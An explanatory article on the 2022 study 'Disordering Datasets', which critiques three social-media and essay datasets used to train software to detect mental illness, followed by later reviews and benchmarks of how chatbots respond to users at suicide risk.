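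None of the 22 recommendations in the two annual reports deals with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or with the risk that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Her name on the reports is therefore not evidence of her views on these subjects, and her profiles at AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute don't mention them.

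## The 2022 study of datasets for detecting mental illness

AI Now's 2019 report mentioned attempts to diagnose depression and schizophrenia from social media posts. In *Disordering Datasets*, Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas (2022) examined three of the datasets researchers use for this kind of work. They argue that data scientists who treat mental illness as a pattern to detect lose much of what matters to the people who live with it. The study was part of the Algorithmic Care Project, and Mathur led the analysis.

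### Training data, labels and benchmarks

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Most NLP systems for detecting mental illness learn from examples. Researchers collect thousands of texts, called training data, and label each one, for example as "depressed" or "not depressed". The software adjusts itself until its predictions mostly agree with the labels. The researchers then test it on labeled texts that were not in the training data.

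Data scientists often call the labels "ground truth". A label may come from a psychiatrist who examined the writer, or from a sentence where the writer mentioned having depression. The software treats both the same way, so here, as in affect recognition, a high score means little unless the labels are sound.

A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed task, on which research teams compare their systems. Mathur and colleagues studied a research community that runs a yearly benchmark contest. They use the pseudonyms "the Workshop" for the community and "the Collective Challenge" for the contest because they wanted to criticize common practices, not particular people. The Workshop was meant to bring computer scientists together with psychiatrists and psychologists, but computer and data scientists made up most of the competing teams, and Mathur and colleagues saw no sign that patients took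 part.

The teams look for "signals" of illness in language. An explicit signal is a statement such as "I have been diagnosed with depression". An implicit signal is a pattern the writer may not notice, such as swearing more often or changing the subject a lot. Implicit signals interest researchers most, since they might reveal an illness that someone has not disclosed.

### How the authors read the datasets

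Mathur and colleagues used situational analysis, a method from the sociologist Adele Clarke and her collaborators. The researcher maps everything that bears on a situation, including institutions, technologies, popular ideas and people, even those who have no say in it. The team collected research papers, funding agencies' reports, websites and blog posts, and transcribed podcasts and talks by Workshop members. Because they worked from public material, they could have missed doubts the dataset builders kept to themselves.

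The three authors also did a "close reading" of the datasets. Each independently read all three datasets and their documentation and noted themes, and then they compared notes. They began with technical matters, such as how much cleaning a file needed, then asked what each column meant socially. For instance, a programmer may treat the father's occupation as a number, but the column also reflects how British officials once ranked families. The analysis took a year.

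| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels | Prediction task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School Essay | A long-running British study of people born in 1958 | Over 10,000 childhood essays and over 4,000 from age 50 | Teachers' behavior ratings at 11; distress questionnaires at 23, 33, 42 and 50 | Present and future psychological health |
| Reddit | Posts by people who had used a suicide support forum | 10,000 users, 1.5 million posts | Experts' ratings of suicide risk | Degree of suicide risk |
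| Twitter | Public tweets | 600 users, 3,000 tweets each | Users' own statements that they had a diagnosis | Depression or PTSD |

### Two children and a teacher's rating

For the School Essay dataset, children spent half an hour writing about the life they imagined leading at 25. One child hoped to become a draftsman, live near a river and later join the navy. Another imagined being a nurse who kept fish and watched cowboy films. The paper's text dates the essays to the "late 1960s", which fits the children turning 11 in 1969, but one table dates them to the 1950s.

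Teachers rated both children on the Bristol Social Adjustment Guide, where a higher score means more signs of problem behavior. The child who wanted to be a sailor scored 4 and the one who wanted to be a nurse scored 57. Both had the same class label, "skilled manual", based on their fathers' jobs, and nothing in either essay explains the difference in scores.

Mathur and colleagues suspect that teachers' views of class, race and gender influenced such ratings, so "poor" could become a stand-in for "troubled". Software trained on the ratings would repeat the prejudices of 1960s classrooms. The dataset's builders had suggested that such systems might be most valuable where a full assessment costs too much, which could mean using them on poor children. Mathur and colleagues call this a misalignment between the history behind health information and a way of collecting data that ignores that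 history.

The two children had the same class label, so their cases can't demonstrate class bias. They do show how much the label leaves out: the mother's pay, the family's ethnicity and the size of the household. Two essays also can't show that children's writing carries no information about their health, because a weak tendency across 10,000 essays could be real and still be invisible to someone reading only two. The argument about time is stronger. Children now write about different jobs and films, so a system that worked for the 1958 generation would need testing again before anyone used it on children today.

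### People who already knew they were at risk

The Reddit dataset contains posts from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and from other forums its users posted in. Experts rated each person's risk with a standard guide that covered thoughts, feelings and any mention of a method. The dataset's creators wanted to distinguish degrees of risk because specialists are scarce and have to see the people in most danger first.

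Many of the people whose posts Mathur and colleagues read already knew that they were depressed and suicidal. They had looked for help without success: some couldn't pay for therapy, some had tried drugs that didn't work, and others no longer trusted clinicians. The researchers ask what happens after software flags someone who has spent months looking for a psychiatrist who takes their insurance. They see a mismatch between people's experience of broken local services, which Kaziunas had also described in Jackson, and the hope that AI will make up for those services.

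The study does not include a count of how many posters were in this position. People who write in a suicide forum are bound to know that they have suicidal thoughts, so the finding is weak evidence about people who have not recognized their own danger. This is also a problem for the dataset, because software that learns from people who openly say they are suicidal may fail to recognize someone who hides it.

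### A veteran with the wrong age

To build the Twitter dataset, researchers looked for users who said they had depression or PTSD, and a human reader checked that each statement seemed genuine. They then added comparison users of similar age and gender, because mental illness varies with both. Many users don't give their age or gender, so the researchers used software to estimate these details.

One user in the PTSD group describes himself as a Vietnam veteran, but the software estimated his age at about 34. If he is telling the truth, that estimate is far too low. A soldier who was 18 when the last US combat troops left Vietnam in 1973 would have turned 34 in 1989, about 17 years before Twitter existed.

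A man's PTSD label does not depend on his age, but the choice of people to compare him with does. If he is in his sixties and the researchers match him with people in their thirties, the system may learn to treat signs of age, such as talk of an old war, as signs of PTSD. Asking a sample of users for their real ages would show how common such mismatches are.

Mathur and colleagues also found that the dataset favors people who tweet a lot and that some accounts look automated. It treats all users as if they wrote the same way, although communities on Twitter have their own jokes and customs. They describe a misalignment between how people really talk online, which depends on their community, and the wish for clean data on what patients do between appointments.

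### "Deleting the social"

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied the builders of early medical AI, wrote that their systems "deleted the social", meaning they left out the human setting of the work. Mathur and colleagues found the same habit among dataset builders. They think a dataset can do further harm and "disorder" the experience of illness by presenting it as a medical defect for software to find.

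The title plays on "disorder" as a noun for a psychiatric illness and as a verb meaning to throw something into confusion. The authors propose "disordering datasets", which means examining data scientists' practices instead of searching patients' data for disorder.

The authors ask for reflexivity, which means that researchers keep examining how their own position affects their work. A team would ask whose knowledge counts, who might be harmed and whom the data leave out, and would include people from outside computing from the start. The authors tried this themselves by asking whether they would want their own relatives in such a dataset. They also worried that their paper's title might lend respectability to a word that many patients dislike.

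Kaziunas and her co-authors doubt that consulting patients about the design will fix every misalignment. They write that where a system harms patients, the only option may be to refuse to build it or to dismantle it. This leaves open how a team could recognize such a system before building it.

Mathur and colleagues credit the Workshop for its safeguards. The builders of the social media datasets tried to remove usernames and web addresses. Anyone who wanted those datasets had to show ethics board approval and sign an agreement. The Reddit team also let the American Association of Suicidology oversee its data. Notes that came with the datasets often called for randomized trials before clinical use.

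Workshop researchers also described opt-in monitoring as the best arrangement. According to the study, this fits badly with the interest in implicit signals. Some of the same researchers valued data from people who did not know anyone was looking for signs of illness, and discussed alerting a clinician without necessarily telling the person.

### The case for early detection

Clinicians miss a lot because they see patients so rarely. Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) note in *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* that a typical session may last 15 to 20 minutes and that nobody monitors the patient between appointments. A person's mood can change completely before the next appointment, and some patients won't mention suicidal thoughts even when a doctor asks.

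Guhan, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 20 developers of tools that infer mental or neurological conditions from sensor data. The developers expected the tools to pick up patterns too subtle for a clinician to notice. They also thought a clinician should interpret the results in light of the patient's history, so they share some of the concerns in *Disordering Datasets*.

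Ranking people by risk can help even when care is scarce. If a crisis service has ten counselors and 500 messages waiting, a fairly accurate ranking could save a life that would be lost if counselors answered in order of arrival. Mathur and colleagues would rather see better services than better ranking, but counselors working now still have to decide which messages to answer first.

Screening the general public is harder to justify. Suppose that 1 in 200 people is at high risk, and that software catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would find 400 of the 500 at risk and raise 4,975 false alarms, so only about one flag in 13 would be correct. The notes for one Collective Challenge warned of this problem and added that even correct flags could bring in more cases than the health system could handle.

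*Disordering Datasets* gives reasons to expect that a system with a good benchmark score might do little for patients. It did not measure patients' outcomes or the accuracy of any model, and a trial could still prove that expectation wrong.

### Which problems persist

The study covers one research community and three datasets that outsiders could obtain. Companies keep their data private, and US law restricts access to clinical records. The authors nevertheless consider the three datasets typical of the field, and later reviews mostly support this view.

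Gong, Dai and colleagues, in *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, reviewed 229 datasets from 2001 to 2025. Most labels relied on users' own statements, membership of an online community or other indirect evidence. The errors in such labels are systematic, because how much people disclose depends on stigma, their access to care and the platform's customs. The reviewers also found that clinicians often joined projects late, if at all. Their review strongly supports the 2022 study, since they work in NLP themselves and want the field to succeed.

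New datasets still use the old methods. *MindSET* (2025) relies on phrases in which users report a diagnosis. For *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), researchers collected posts from mental health forums and, for comparison, from forums on topics such as sports, politics and bicycle touring. Common phrases in the mental health posts included "my psychiatrist" and "antipsychotics". A system could separate these groups by topic alone, without learning how people with depression write about other subjects.

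*How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026), a study of eight conditions on Reddit, also cites some direct evidence on accuracy from earlier research, in which models trained on common social media labels did poorly on patients with a clinical diagnosis. Mathur and colleagues had reason to suspect this kind of failure but did not test for it.

Some dataset builders now state such limits plainly. *MATCHA* (2026), a dataset of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, states that its main benchmark predicts which group a user belongs to and should not be used to infer illness from ordinary posts. The warning is useful but can't prevent such use.

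Clinical data would give better labels, but they are hard to get. Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, found 89 clinical datasets. Many had fewer than 200 participants, and most were closed to outside researchers. Puspo and colleagues reviewed 45 text datasets from outside social media, most of them clinical. Of these 45, 33 dealt with depression and about 62 percent were in English. Most of the papers did not explain their choice of diagnostic tool.

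Culture affects clinical data as well. Mandal and colleagues cite research in which anxious Americans commonly feared a heart attack, while anxious Cambodians described blocked or sore limbs. A system trained only on the American patients might fail to detect anxiety in the Cambodians, even if a psychiatrist had confirmed every label.

### What has changed with chatbots

In 2022 the typical system classified posts that people had written for other people to read. Many people now tell a chatbot about their distress, and it has to reply. Researchers therefore need to test how the chatbot responds over a whole conversation, as well as whether it detects when a user is in danger.

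They often use simulated patients for this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), software simulated ten users in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. The users had different levels of suicide risk, and some were open about it while others were guarded. Including guarded users partly answers the objection to training data from people who openly say they are suicidal.

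Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *K-Bench*, with 33 models and 200 simulated cases covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. The best models scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk, while the weakest setup scored 52. Models averaged 99.8 on clinical judgment but only 79.9 on exploring a risk, which includes finding out more about the person's situation.

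Expert labels are still a problem because experts can disagree. When Vowels and colleagues compared pairs of clinicians who had rated the same conversation, the two chose the same level of suicide risk only 65.7 percent of the time. The Reddit dataset also relied on experts to grade suicide risk, and they may well have disagreed sometimes too.

The simulated patients need more checking too. Vowels and colleagues compared them with 50 conversations between real people and a chatbot and found the language was similar. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison cannot show whether a simulated suicidal patient talks like a real one. Simulated patients also cannot report real obstacles to care, such as a six-month waiting list at a clinic.

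Developers also build training data from invented therapy conversations, which protect patients' privacy and can include conditions for which real records are scarce. But all 16 synthetic datasets that Mandal and colleagues list are in English or Chinese, and most contain only text. They rarely follow a patient over time, as a therapist would.

Newer systems raise the same question as the older ones about whose account counts. In six years of research among developers and clinicians for *Building the Moral Infrastructure of Mental Health AI*, Vale (2026) repeatedly met the view that sensor data are more reliable than what patients say about themselves. She also writes that product and safety teams at chatbot companies now decide how to answer a user who mentions self-harm, sometimes with advice from clinicians but rarely through any public process.
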